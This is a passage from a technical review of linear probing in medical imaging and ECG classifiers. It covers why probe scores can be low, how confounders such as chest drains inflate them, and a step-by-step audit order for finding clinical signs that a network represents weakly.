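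That explanation is plausible. They balanced the data for each probe, so 25 images with regression structures would leave about 50 images for training and validation together. Even if all 50 had been used for validation, the accuracy would have had a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a cutoff of 55% could easily exclude a sign that the network represents. The same layer of the same network also gave better results for these three signs on derm7pt. Only PH2 had labels for asymmetry and the number of colors, but the probes for asymmetry in two directions and for three or more colors both passed the cutoff.

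Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, set a stricter threshold for two convolutional networks, one shallow and one deep, that diagnose heart conditions from ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks' filters slide along time instead of across an image. For each feature and layer, the team trained 10 probes on each of 10 separately trained copies of the network, and ignored the feature in that layer unless the probes' accuracy was above 70%.

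They tested three rules that cardiologists use. The first is a main heartbeat spike (the QRS complex) wider than 120 milliseconds, a sign of left bundle branch block, in which the signal reaches the left side of the heart late. The second is the Sokolow-Lyon index, which adds the heights of two waves and suggests a thickened left ventricle if the total exceeds 3.5 millivolts. The third is a set of criteria for the Q waves that a past heart attack can leave. The team reports that both networks used all three rules in every layer, so the probes must have passed 70% in each. An age over 75 met all of the team's conditions for use in only one layer of the shallow network and two of the deep one. This doesn't show that the networks represent age poorly, because a layer could also fail if the feature's effect on the diagnosis varied too much between runs.

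Wagner and colleagues were unlikely to find a weakly represented rule because of how they chose which rules to probe. They had written out a dozen diagnostic rules as formulas, and for each disease they probed the one that agreed best with the diagnosis in the data. Training pushes a network to separate the diagnoses, so it will probably make those rules the easiest for a probe to detect. A rule that matters for only a few patients is more likely to be weakly represented, but they did not probe any such rule separately.

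Their threshold can also hide a gap. Software used measurements from each ECG to determine whether it met a rule, so a network trained to predict the result should be highly accurate. A probe with 75% accuracy would pass the test but still be far less accurate than that network.

### Features that are hard to read from any network

Some features score low no matter which network researchers probe. The most systematic evidence comes from *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, which probed 93 retinal networks for each of 93 variables, including age, blood tests, medication and visual acuity. None of the variables was an eye disease or a lesion, so the results don't show that any clinical sign is weakly represented.

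Height was the clearest failure, with an R² never above 0.3. Even the network trained to predict height did poorly, and probes for height scored higher on networks that had learned to predict sex or blood testosterone. Both are correlated with height and easier to predict from the retina, so learning them may have given those networks more useful features. An R² of 0.25 for height in a retinopathy classifier would therefore mostly reflect how hard height is to predict from the retina.

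In general, probe scores depended more on which variable the probe predicted than on which variable the network had learned to predict. Probes could detect age, most measures of visual acuity, and whether the photograph showed the left or right eye in almost any of the networks. Ranking features by raw probe score would therefore mostly sort them by how hard they are to predict. To find a feature that one classifier represents poorly, developers need to compare its score with the same feature's score in other networks, or with the ceiling.

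The researchers also tested whether correlations between variables could explain the scores. They tried to predict each variable using only the true value of the variable the network was trained to predict. These predictions were usually much less accurate than those made from the network's activations. One exception was systolic blood pressure, which age predicted about as well as the activations of a network trained to predict age.

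Scores also varied by layer. For variables the network itself had learned, they leveled off or kept rising in the final layers. For other variables, they usually peaked around layers 6 and 7 or layers 11 and 12 of the 19, then fell toward the output. Scores for a clinical sign outside a classifier's training labels might fall in the same way.

### Whole diagnoses and small lesions in recent studies

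Some recent work probes medical networks for whole diagnoses, so it can't show which signs are weakly represented. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss for Brain MRI Contrast Dose* (2026) compared frozen networks on a knee ligament task and a breast task. On the knee task, the average AUC was 0.96 for a convolutional network pretrained on radiology images, 0.89 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on everyday photographs, 0.86 for VGG16, an older convolutional network also pretrained on photographs, and 0.69 for BrainIAC, a non-convolutional model for brain scans. The scores suggest that a network represents a diagnosis better if its training data resembled the test images. They don't show whether BrainIAC missed torn fibers, swelling or something else.

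*Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) probes frozen transformers simply for whether a kidney is abnormal, and compares the results with those of untrained and fine-tuned networks. The best layer of the best frozen network had an AUC of 0.605, compared with 0.544 for the best layer of an untrained copy and 0.840 after fine-tuning the pretrained network. The frozen network's score was much closer to the untrained network's than to the fine-tuned one's, although the fine-tuned network also received a full mask with the scan, which may account for part of the gap. The probes received each channel's average over the whole feature map, which can dilute the effect of a small lesion.

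Dilution does seem to be a problem in chest X-rays. Muthyala and colleagues also worked with transformers, which divide an image into patches and typically compute one vector for each patch and another, the class token, that summarizes the whole image. According to *CANDOR* (2026), a later paper on frozen medical networks, their probes could not detect small artificial changes using the class token. When they pooled only the patch vectors inside the marked region, the probes detected both these changes and small lesions. Small size is thus the best-supported reason for a low score in this literature, but the weakness is in the summary vector, not the whole network. Convolutional classifiers that average each channel over the whole image may have the same problem.

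### One direction or a weighted sum

Researchers sometimes look for a feature in a single activation instead of training a probe on all the activations, and the two methods can differ greatly in which features appear weak. *CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both for an ECG model, a transformer with six layers. Each layer outputs 768 activations for every tenth of a second of each of the 12 leads (the angles from which an ECG records the heart). The model was tested on about 15,000 recordings, using labels from machine-written ECG reports.

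For each finding, they identified the single activation that best separated recordings with and without it. They also trained a logistic regression on all 768 activations, averaged over each recording. The table gives the AUCs at the first and last layers.

| Finding | Best single activation, layer 1 to layer 6 | Linear probe, layer 1 to layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm) | 0.724 to 0.910 | 0.819 to 0.973 |
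| Left bundle branch block | 0.887 to 0.891 | 0.962 to 0.984 |
| Heart attack, lower wall | 0.642 to 0.642 | 0.676 to 0.896 |
| Heart attack, front wall | 0.711 to 0.647 | 0.772 to 0.877 |
| Low QRS voltage | 0.642 to 0.654 | 0.694 to 0.870 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 0.653 to 0.631 | 0.715 to 0.853 |

The probes improve with depth for every finding. The best single activation improves a lot for atrial fibrillation and hardly at all for low voltage, but gets worse for front-wall heart attacks. A weighted sum of activations detects these heart attacks better at the last layer than at the first, so looking only at single activations could wrongly suggest that the last layer had lost them. An output layer also computes a weighted sum, so the probe is the better guide to what a classifier could use.

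Probe performance doesn't always keep improving through the last layer. The AUC for front-wall heart attacks peaked at 0.891 in the fourth layer and then fell to 0.877. The average AUC across all 16 diagnoses rose from 0.805 at the first layer to 0.929 at the last, so it doesn't show small declines like this one.

At the last layer, the two lowest probe scores are for a thickened left ventricle and low QRS voltage. Cardiologists judge both partly from the absolute height of the waves, since tall waves suggest a thickened ventricle and low voltage is defined by small ones. But before the model receives a recording, the software rescales each lead to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, which removes most of the information about absolute height. This is probably why both scores are low, although Duan and colleagues did not test it. The probes may still reach 0.85 or more by using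 other changes that accompany these conditions, such as the shape of the waves. If rescaling is the cause, the preprocessing needs to change, because more training can't recover information removed before the model receives the recording.

Even these two findings are weak only by comparison. An AUC of 0.853 would be good for many signs on a chest X-ray, and without a ceiling we don't know how much better a dedicated network would do on the same rescaled recordings.

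### Has a low score explained a classifier's misses?

None of these studies showed that a feature with a low probe score accounted for the classifier's errors. This is a serious gap, because the main reason to look for weakly represented signs is to find out why a classifier misses disease. Graziani and colleagues did not check whether their network missed tumors whose nuclei were abnormal mainly in shape, and Lucieri and colleagues did not check whether melanomas with a low-scoring sign were more likely to be misclassified. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described missed cases of collapsed lung in patients without chest drains, but a radiologist found these by reviewing the errors, without using a probe.

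The nearest case concerns vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on chest X-rays, and two, HuatuoGPT and Qwen, recognized almost none of the collapsed lungs. The study trained probes for collapsed lung on each model's last layer, using a public X-ray collection, and the results seemed to explain the failure. The probes' AUCs were 0.613 and 0.545 for the two failing models and 0.786 and 0.819 for the two that worked, and the intervals did not overlap.

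The evidence for weak representation was much weaker when the test was repeated on a collection with cleaner labels. Probes on the failing models now reached AUCs between 0.72 and 0.75. A classifier with an AUC in that range could find many of the collapsed lungs if it accepted some false alarms, but these models found almost none. Their last layers held useful information about the condition, so weak representation can be at most part of the reason for the misses.

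This case also involves the diagnosis itself rather than a sign of it. A direct test of the method would start with a sign whose probe scores well below its ceiling, then check whether the classifier misses more disease when that sign is the only evidence. The developers could then retrain the network with labels for the sign. If the probe score and detection of those cases both improved, while detection of other cases changed little, that would be good evidence that the weak representation had caused the misses.

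### Features that nobody put on the list

A probe can test only for features that someone has thought of and labeled. Wagner and colleagues could compute their labels from ECG measurements, but they point out that medical imaging often has no agreed measurements of this kind. A list drawn up by clinicians also omits anything they don't normally look for. For example, few ophthalmologists would have listed a patient's sex among the features of a retinal photograph, although networks can detect it.

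*CADENCE* uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features without labels. The idea is that a network may represent more features than it has activations, by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. A single activation then responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder tries to separate them by rewriting the activations *x* as a longer list *z* in which most entries are zero:

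*z* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d*z* + *b*.

Here *W*ₑ and *W*_d are tables of weights, *b* and *b*ₑ are offsets, and TopK keeps only the largest values. Training adjusts the weights and offsets so that the reconstruction *x̂* is as close as possible to *x*. Duan and colleagues turned each set of 768 activations into 8,192 values, which they call atoms, and kept about 128 of them at a time. They trained the autoencoder on nine million sets of activations from 150,000 recordings, without diagnostic labels.

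Some atoms matched known findings. One responds to the long pause between beats in a slow heart rhythm, and another to single premature beats. For each of the 16 diagnoses, the team picked the best atom at the last layer and the best original activation. The atoms had an average AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the activations. This comparison slightly favors the atoms, because the team made its picks on the same test patients and had 8,192 atoms to choose from but only 768 activations. Combining the atoms in a probe also helped, but it raised the average AUC only from 0.929 to 0.946.

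To describe atoms without relying on a list of findings, the team gave a language model the stretches of ECG that activated an atom most and asked it to describe the pattern. They tested each description by having the model use it to predict how strongly the atom would respond to new stretches. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.65 across 1,000 atoms. These were the easier cases, because the team drew them at random from the 2,991 atoms left after excluding those that rarely responded, responded to almost everything or were not specific to particular leads.

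Another way to find unlabeled features is to compare successive layers. *How BiomedCLIP Builds Its Understanding of Chest X-Rays, Layer by Layer* does this for BiomedCLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions from biomedical papers. The researchers took 2,500 chest X-rays, measured how similar each pair was in one layer and in the next, and looked for groups that had moved closer together. They then examined each group to see what its images had in common.

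The first layers grouped X-rays by brightness, visible wires and devices, and the patient's position. In the middle layers, some groups shared the style of the letter that marks the left side of the film, a feature few radiologists would think to probe. Ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch that can indicate pneumonia, was first grouped with gas bubbles in the stomach and became a distinct group between blocks 8 and 9. By the last block, one group contained X-rays with an opaque right lung and a clear left one. The researchers call these results preliminary and ask radiologists to check them. They named the groups by eye and did not report probe scores, so it isn't known how reliably any layer separates these features.

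Both methods find only features that a network has, so an audit for missing features still needs a list of signs to check. If the network ignores a sign completely, no atom will respond to it and no layer will group images by it. Even when no single atom detects a sign well, the network may still represent it across several atoms. For a thickened left ventricle, the best of the 8,192 atoms had an AUC of 0.684, but a probe that combined the atoms reached 0.875.

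## Does a low probe score mean that the feature is missing?

A low probe score for a medical classifier can have several causes, which call for different remedies. The network may lack the feature or hold it in an unusable form, which is how researchers have often interpreted low scores, according to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of work on language models. But the labels may also be wrong, or the software may have shrunk the images until the feature was no longer visible. If either problem caused a low score for microaneurysms, developers would waste their time retraining the network to recognize them.

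### Signs that no weighted sum can detect

Suppose one channel of a chest X-ray classifier is active when the left lung looks unusually dark, and another when the right lung does. A collapsed lung usually darkens one side, while overinflated lungs or an overexposed film darken both. The useful sign is therefore darkness on one side only, which means that exactly one channel is active. If all four combinations are equally common, every weighted sum of the two channels has an AUC of 0.5 for this sign, as with the two-pixel edge. A small neural network given the same channels can reach 1.0.

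In real data, a linear probe will rarely miss an encoded sign so completely. If both lungs are dark in only 10% of the images without the sign, adding the two channels gives an AUC of 0.90, because the sum ranks every image with the sign above the other 90% of images without it. So a nonlinear encoding may well lower a linear probe's score without bringing it down to chance.

Linear probes also perform poorly when a feature corresponds to an intermediate value. On an X-ray, a collapsed lung looks less dense than a normal one and a lung full of fluid looks denser. If the network represents density along a single direction, no threshold on that direction separates normal lungs from both kinds of abnormal lung.

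Developers can test for a nonlinear encoding by training a second probe with one small hidden layer on the same activations and patients. They can also give the logistic regression the squares and products of the activations as extra inputs. With 2,048 activations there are about 2.1 million of these, so they would first need to reduce the activations to perhaps 20 combinations that capture most of the variation, which leaves 210 squares and products.

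Sometimes the stronger probe finds nothing more than the linear one does. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check on sequence models, which process strings of symbols rather than images. In a transformer trained on one target, the linear probe scored 0.961 at the second layer and the neural probe scored 0.969. In a transformer trained on a different target, the linear probe scored 0.560 at that layer and the neural probe scored 0.525, so the linear probe's low score was not due to its being linear.

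Even if the neural probe succeeds where the linear probe fails, the classifier may still have a weakness. The output layer computes only a weighted sum of the penultimate layer's activations, so it can't extract a nonlinearly encoded sign from them any better than the linear probe can. The same result in a middle layer would be less worrying, because later layers could still convert the sign into a form that the output layer can use.

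### How strong should the probe be?

When a neural probe succeeds and a linear one fails, it is hard to tell whether the classifier already represented the sign or the probe learned to compute it. Language model researchers have argued about this for years.

The argument for strong probes is that a weak probe can miss information that is there. No probe can reliably predict the labels of new cases without that information, so the best score that any probe achieves should be the closest to the truth. According to Belinkov, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) takes this view and argues for using the most complex probe available.

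Taken to its limit, this argument makes probing pointless, because a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), a complex probe with unlimited data would measure the information in the original sentence and reveal little about the network. With an X-ray classifier, this would be like attaching a second full network to the first layer and crediting the classifier with whatever the second network learned.

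Hewitt and Liang found a task on which stronger probes did score higher. The probe had to pick which word in a sentence a given word attaches to grammatically. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned a fixed rule to attach to itself, to the first word or to the last. A bilinear probe is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
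|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The neural probes gained three to five points on grammar, but they learned the arbitrary rules about as well. The gain could reflect grammatical structure that ELMo encodes nonlinearly, or just the probes' greater ability to learn, and we can't tell which from these figures.

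One compromise is to use a small neural probe. On the part-of-speech task, Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10. Accuracy on the real task hardly changed, at 97.2%, while accuracy on the control task fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Dropout, a common precaution that randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably help. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues against judging a probe by performance or complexity alone. Belinkov reports a related proposal to publish accuracy for probes ranging from simple to complex.

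The two camps disagree less in practice than in theory. Supporters of the information view have their own baseline, which compares the information in the full activations with that in a deliberately reduced version of them. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that this baseline and Hewitt and Liang's selectivity mostly favored the same probes. Smaller probes were generally better by both measures, and a small penalty on the weights helped.

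The objection to strong probes is also weaker at the penultimate layer of a convolutional classifier. ResNet-50 reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2,048 activations, which may not preserve the whole image. If a small neural probe detects the pleural line there, the activations at least retain that information. Developers should run both the neural and the linear probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the neural probe beats the linear one by as much on the copy, there is no reason to think that training produced the nonlinear encoding.

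### Small signs and pooling

Pooling can hide a sign that the network detects well. Suppose a short stretch of pleural line raises one channel by 10 in a single cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Mean pooling spreads this over 49 cells, so the pooled activation rises by only 10/49, or about 0.20. If the pooled values follow normal curves with the same spread in images with and without the line, then

AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2)).

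δ is the difference between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation between images, and Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*. With δ = 0.20 and σ = 0.3, the AUC is only about 0.68, even though the channel responded strongly in the right place.

A probe combines many channels, which can make up for some of this. If ten channels responded in the same way and their other variation was independent, the best weighted sum would have an AUC above 0.9. Channels in a real network tend to vary together, so the gain would usually be smaller.

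Maximum pooling would keep the full value of 10, but it would also keep a high value produced by something other than the feature. A fold of skin, for example, can look like a pleural line on an X-ray. If half of the normal images contained a fold that also produced a 10, that channel's AUC under maximum pooling would be at most 0.75. *Multi-resolution Outlier Pooling for Sorghum Classification* (2021), a study of crop images, describes mean pooling as suited to features spread evenly across an image and maximum pooling as suited to sparse ones. In an image with several small objects of interest, such as a retina with a handful of microaneurysms, mean pooling gives them too little weight and maximum pooling counts only one.

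Pawlowski, Bhooshan and colleagues (2019), in *Needles in Haystacks*, compared four kinds of pooling on small objects. They trained convolutional networks on images labeled only as containing the object or not, so their results are about whole networks rather than probes. The object was a handwritten 3 among other digits in one task and a patch of cancer in a microscope image in the other. The choice of pooling made little difference for large digits, but maximum pooling did best for small ones. For the smallest patches of cancer, mean pooling and attention pooling (an average with learned weights) did best. The cancer result is less certain because each training set had only about 20 to 235 distinct lesions.

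Since no kind of pooling suits every sign, developers can also fit a probe to single cells of the feature map, using all the channels at each cell as inputs. If experts have drawn boxes around the sign, cells inside a box are positive examples and all other cells are negative ones. To score a new image, the developers apply the probe to every cell and take the highest result. This can still be misleading in late layers, where one cell responds to a large part of the image and the sign may affect cells outside its box.

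Another option is to skip pooling and give the probe every activation in the grid. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that concept activation vectors made this way can depend on where the feature appears. When they trained probes on images with stripes in only one part, the vectors represented stripes in that part. A probe for a collapsed lung could get a low score for the same reason if nearly all its training examples were on the right and many test cases were on the left.

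Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking for this with spatial norms. The spatial norm of a grid cell is the square root of the sum of the probe's squared weights across all channels in that cell. If the norms are much larger in some cells than in others, the probe depends mostly on those cells. The team averaged over 30 probes with different negative images, because a single probe often showed an uneven pattern by chance.

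In a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, probes for dark borders (black areas at the edge of some photographs) had their largest weights near the top of the image. Flipping the training images at random made these probes more accurate, although their weights remained uneven. Flips are riskier with chest X-rays because a mirror image puts the heart on the wrong side.

If a probe can read the sign only without mean pooling, the reason for the low score depends on the layer. In a middle layer, the developers added the pooling for the probe, so the low score was an artifact of their measurement. At the penultimate layer of a network that uses mean pooling, the output layer receives the same diluted values as the probe, so the classifier detects the sign locally but loses most of it in pooling, just before the diagnosis.

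### Signs lost between layers

A network can also detect a sign in its middle layers and discard it later. Alain and Bengio mention earlier work that reconstructed images from the activations of different layers. A surprising amount of detail had disappeared by the end of the network. Developers can check whether this happened to a clinical sign by fitting the same probe at several depths and seeing where the score peaks.

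*What shapes feature representations?* shows why researchers should compare a probe's score with its score on an untrained network. The study used artificial images in which shape, texture and color varied independently, and trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of the three. Probes for the other two features usually did worse on the trained network than on an untrained one, but still better than chance. In AlexNet, the scores for these two features also fell from the last convolutional layer toward the output. But the same fall occurred in the untrained AlexNet, so the architecture partly caused it. Only a steeper fall than in the untrained copy suggests that training discarded the feature.

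Information about features that a task doesn't require can rise and then fall across a network's layers. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (2024) studied networks trained to report the direction of a target while other features of the image varied. Single units held more information about the irrelevant features in the middle layers than in the first or last layers. The networks only partly suppressed these features, which still affected their responses.

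Small signs are harder to compare across layers because pooling dilutes them by different amounts. One cell makes up 1/784 of the average in a 28 by 28 grid and 1/49 in a 7 by 7 grid. A low score in an early layer may reflect this dilution, so single-cell probes give a fairer comparison. Loss of location can also lower scores. In the melanoma network, probes for dark borders and dark corners became less accurate in later layers, which Nicolson and colleagues attribute to the spatial nature of both features.

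If a linear probe can read a sign in the middle of the network but not at the penultimate layer, the output layer still does not receive it. However, the network already has filters that detect the sign, so retraining only the later layers might be enough to recover it.

### Wrong labels and too few examples

Label errors pull the measured AUC toward 0.5, however well the network represents the sign. Suppose that a fraction α of the test images marked positive lack the sign and that a fraction β of those marked negative have it. If the errors are random, then

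measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − 0.5).

With α = 0.30 and β = 0.05, a probe with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of 0.76, and a perfect probe would appear to have about 0.83. The loss may be smaller than the formula suggests because real errors are seldom random. Experts tend to overlook faint signs, and a probe would also give these low scores. Errors in the training labels can lower the score further by making the probe itself worse.

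The choice of negative images can create such errors. Many studies of concept activation vectors use randomly chosen images as negatives, some of which may contain the sign. In derm7pt, the larger skin collection that Lucieri and colleagues used, about 40% of the images have streaks. If developers drew the negatives for a streaks probe at random from derm7pt, β would be 0.4, and even a perfect probe would have a measured AUC of 0.80.

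Nicolson and colleagues found that the choice of negatives affected probe accuracy when they tested the melanoma network with images from this collection. With random negatives, probes for signs that dermatologists use were 50–65% accurate. With only negatives that experts had marked as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. The network had an AUC of 0.91 for melanoma, so someone who saw only the first scores might have concluded that it detected melanoma without using these signs.

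However, the higher scores were not clearly better evidence. The directions for the regular and irregular versions of a sign should differ, but they were often the most similar of all. The team suspected this was because both probes had used the same negatives, and concluded that neither set of directions was good enough for their further analysis. They also had only 70 images per sign, while a probe on an unpooled layer of 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 has 100,352 weights to fit.

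Two checks can expose these problems. An expert can relabel a sample of the test images without seeing the original labels, including some whose labels contradict the probe's confident predictions. The developers can also train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training patients. If the AUC is still rising when all the patients are used, the probe needs more examples and the low score is weak evidence about the network. If the AUC has leveled off well below the ceiling, a shortage of training images is less likely to be the cause. The confidence interval accounts for a separate problem, too few positives in the test set.

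### Signs lost before the first layer

Most convolutional classifiers receive a shrunken copy of the image. When software reduces an X-ray from 1,024 pixels across to 224, a line that was two pixels wide covers less than half a pixel. Averaging it with its surroundings removes more than half of its contrast. A small spot loses even more, because it shrinks in both directions. When a retinal photograph is reduced from 2,400 pixels across to 300, a spot four pixels wide fills only a quarter of one pixel. If noise hides what remains, no probe on any layer can recover it.

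To test this, developers can train the ceiling network twice, once on images at the size the classifier receives and once at full resolution. If it detects the sign only at full resolution, the sign is lost in preprocessing. If it also detects the sign in the small images, the developers have to look for the loss inside the classifier. They could also ask radiologists to read the small images, since any sign that experts can still see was not lost in the resizing.

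When the ceiling network fails at both sizes, the sign may still be in the images. Pawlowski and colleagues enlarged the background around their 28 by 28 pixel digits, because shrinking the digits might have damaged them. Every 3 therefore stayed equally sharp, and only its share of the image changed. With about 11,000 training images, their networks reached reasonable accuracy when the digit filled more than 0.3% of the image, but did poorly or no better than chance below that. For cancer tissue, the limit was about 1%. The number of training images needed rose rapidly as the object became smaller.

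The original classifier may also fail to learn a tiny sign, even a perfectly sharp one, because it saw too few examples. Objects in ImageNet, the collection of everyday photographs on which many networks first learn, fill at least 1% of the image, while cancer cells can fill as little as a millionth of 1% of a microscope slide.

### Signs that the network never learned

A classifier doesn't need to learn a sign if other signs already determine the training label. *What shapes feature representations?* tested this by training models on images in which two features each predicted the class perfectly. When the two features were color and shape, color was almost perfectly readable from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less so. In two of the layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When the two features were shape and texture, shape was easier to read. The same features were easier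 to read from ResNet-50.

In each case the network favored the feature that had been easier to decode before training. In some of the study's other experiments, an easier feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. If the same holds in medicine, probing an untrained network might help predict which of several overlapping signs a classifier will miss.

The best-known medical example of such neglect involves o_O, a convolutional network that finished in the top three of a 2015 competition to grade diabetic retinopathy. It predicts one of five grades from its last 1,024 activations. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Detection and Retinal Image Generation*, Niu, Gu and colleagues (2021) built a reversed copy of the network with the same weights to trace those activations back to the pixels that contributed to them.

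The resulting maps responded to microaneurysms, exudates and hemorrhages and did not respond to healthy tissue. But they showed no obvious response to very large hemorrhages or exudates. Niu and colleagues explain this by saying that the network could predict severity from microaneurysms alone, without detecting the large lesions.

This is plausible, but they did not test it. On the grading scale the competition used, microaneurysms alone indicate only mild disease, so they could show that an eye has retinopathy but not how severe it is. The network may have judged severity from smaller hemorrhages, which did appear on the maps. A preference for easy features also doesn't fully explain the result, since a large hemorrhage is easier for a person to see than a microaneurysm, though it may not be easier for a network's filters to detect.

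The maps may be incomplete. At each pooling step, the reversed network passes a signal back only through the cell with the highest value, and it drops negative values. A large, uniform patch might therefore leave little trace even if the network had responded to it. Niu and colleagues also illustrate the finding with selected images and do not report how often it occurred. A probe for large hemorrhages on the 1,024 activations would give more direct evidence. It would need to be tested on eyes with similar numbers of microaneurysms, because the two lesions often occur together.

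Features are probably seldom missing completely. The networks trained on shape, texture or color kept some information about the features they didn't need. Belinkov describes a stricter test on language models, in which he and two colleagues gave a property the same value in every training example, so that learning it could not have helped. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained models. A classifier that doesn't need a sign may therefore still represent it weakly.

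### An order for the checks

Developers can save effort by ruling out problems with the data before they look inside the network, because bad labels or blurred images would spoil all the later comparisons.

1. **Check the labels and the numbers.** Relabel a sample of test images and train the probe on increasing shares of the audit set. If the labels are unreliable, the score is still rising or its interval includes the ceiling, collect better data before going further.
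2. **Check the image.** Train the ceiling network at the classifier's input size and at full resolution. Success only at full resolution means that shrinking removed the sign. Failure at both sizes leaves the question open.
3. **Check the location.** Return to the grid just before the final pooling and try maximum pooling and single-cell probes. If they succeed, the network detects the sign and the usual pooling dilutes it.
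4. **Check the earlier layers.** Use the same kinds of probe at each depth, on both the trained network and an untrained copy. A peak in the middle followed by a steeper fall than in the copy suggests that training discarded the sign.
5. **Check for a nonlinear encoding.** Fit a small neural probe at the same layers, again on both networks. If it succeeds only on the trained one, the network probably represents the sign in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.
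6. **Judge what remains.** If the ceiling is high and every probe stays close to the floor at every layer, absence is the best explanation. If the scores are clearly above the floor but well below the ceiling, the network represents the sign weakly.

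## Can a confounder make a missing feature look present?

A probe can score well for a feature the network doesn't represent if that feature usually occurs with something the network does represent, called a confounder. For example, if most patients with a visible pleural line also have a chest drain, a probe trained to detect the line can score well by detecting the drain.

In a search for weaknesses, a misleadingly high score does more harm than a misleadingly low one. Developers are likely to investigate a low score, and checking the labels, resolution and pooling may show that the network represents the sign after all. After a high score, they assume the network represents the sign, so they have no reason to collect more examples of it or retrain the network, and the classifier continues to miss the same patients.

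### What a drain alone can score

In a hypothetical case, a classifier's activations contain no information about the pleural line but separate images with a chest drain from those without. In the audit set, every image of a collapsed lung shows a pleural line and no other image does. A drain appears in 80% of the collapsed-lung images and 5% of the others. The probe for the pleural line gives every image with a drain the same high score and every other image the same low score.

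The AUC follows from four kinds of pair:

| Image with the line | Image without the line | Share of pairs | Order of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 0.76 | Correct |
| Drain | Drain | 0.04 | Tied |
| No drain | No drain | 0.19 | Tied |
| No drain | Drain | 0.01 | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875. The ceiling for the pleural line in the earlier invented example was 0.91, so developers might well conclude that this network represents the line.

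For untreated patients, who have a collapsed lung but no drain, the AUC is 0.475, slightly worse than chance. Their images get the same score as the 95% of normal images that have no drain and a lower score than the 5% that have one.

Now suppose the network does represent the line to some degree. The probe still ranks every image with a drain above every image without one, but it correctly orders two images with the same drain status with probability *a*. The AUC is then 0.76 + 0.23*a*. It ranges from 0.875 if the network does not represent the line (*a* = 0.5) to 0.99 if it represents the line perfectly (*a* = 1), a difference of only 0.115.

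The usual baselines may not reveal the problem. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with both the drain and the line, so the shuffled score stays near 0.5. A metadata baseline usually misses the drain because metadata rarely record it. An untrained network helps only if its random filters respond to drains. The ceiling can also be wrong, because a second network trained to detect the line may learn to detect drains instead.

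### Has an accurate probe found the intended feature?

*Probing the Probes* tested this on a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs. For each of 148 objects, the researchers trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. They then collected another 50 images without the object that the probe wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to separate these from the original 50 without it. The second probe for horses, for example, had no images of horses in its training data.

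On new images, half of which contained the object, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy and the ordinary probes 81%. The two probes for each object pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

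The 74% probably overstates the role of confounders. A photograph that a probe misclassifies as a horse may show a cow, which has legs and a hide like a horse and also appears in pastures. Legs are part of the horse, not its background, so a probe that responds to them is partly detecting the horse itself.

The researchers ran a more direct test by cutting out the objects and placing them on random backgrounds. The probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this drop may be because the network handles such unnatural pictures badly. But probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%, so this is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Pooling the activations hardly helped the ordinary probes, which still fell from 85% to 57%.

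These probes were trained on 50 positive images with no penalty on the weights, which made them prone to learning a confounder, and their accuracy on the altered images improved with more training data. The figures come from images of everyday objects, so we can't use them to estimate how much confounders inflate probe scores on X-rays. But they show that accuracy on ordinary test images isn't enough to establish what a probe has detected.

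### Drains and scanners in chest X-ray networks

Chest drains affect the predictions of many X-ray models, including recent ones. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that had learned to match X-rays with written text. Each model compared an image with two short phrases, one naming the disease and one meaning that nothing was found, without using a probe.

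Five of the models detected collapsed lungs better on images with drains than on images without. Their scores were 0.09 to 0.30 higher on an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of only 0.45 for collapsed lungs on another collection, so its performance could not drop much on images without drains.

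The gap suggests that the five models have learned to use the drain as a shortcut, meaning a confounder that the classifier itself relies on. But the gap could also arise because patients with drains had larger collapses, which are easier to see.

Sourget and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict patients' sex, race and age from the models' image vectors. The classifiers predicted sex and age better than chance for all six models, although two-dimensional plots of the vectors showed no visible grouping. The AUC of a linear probe for sex ranged from 0.59 for MedCLIP to 0.98 for MedImageInsight. If a sign is more common in men or in older people, a probe for that sign could detect sex or age instead, and a plot would not reveal this.

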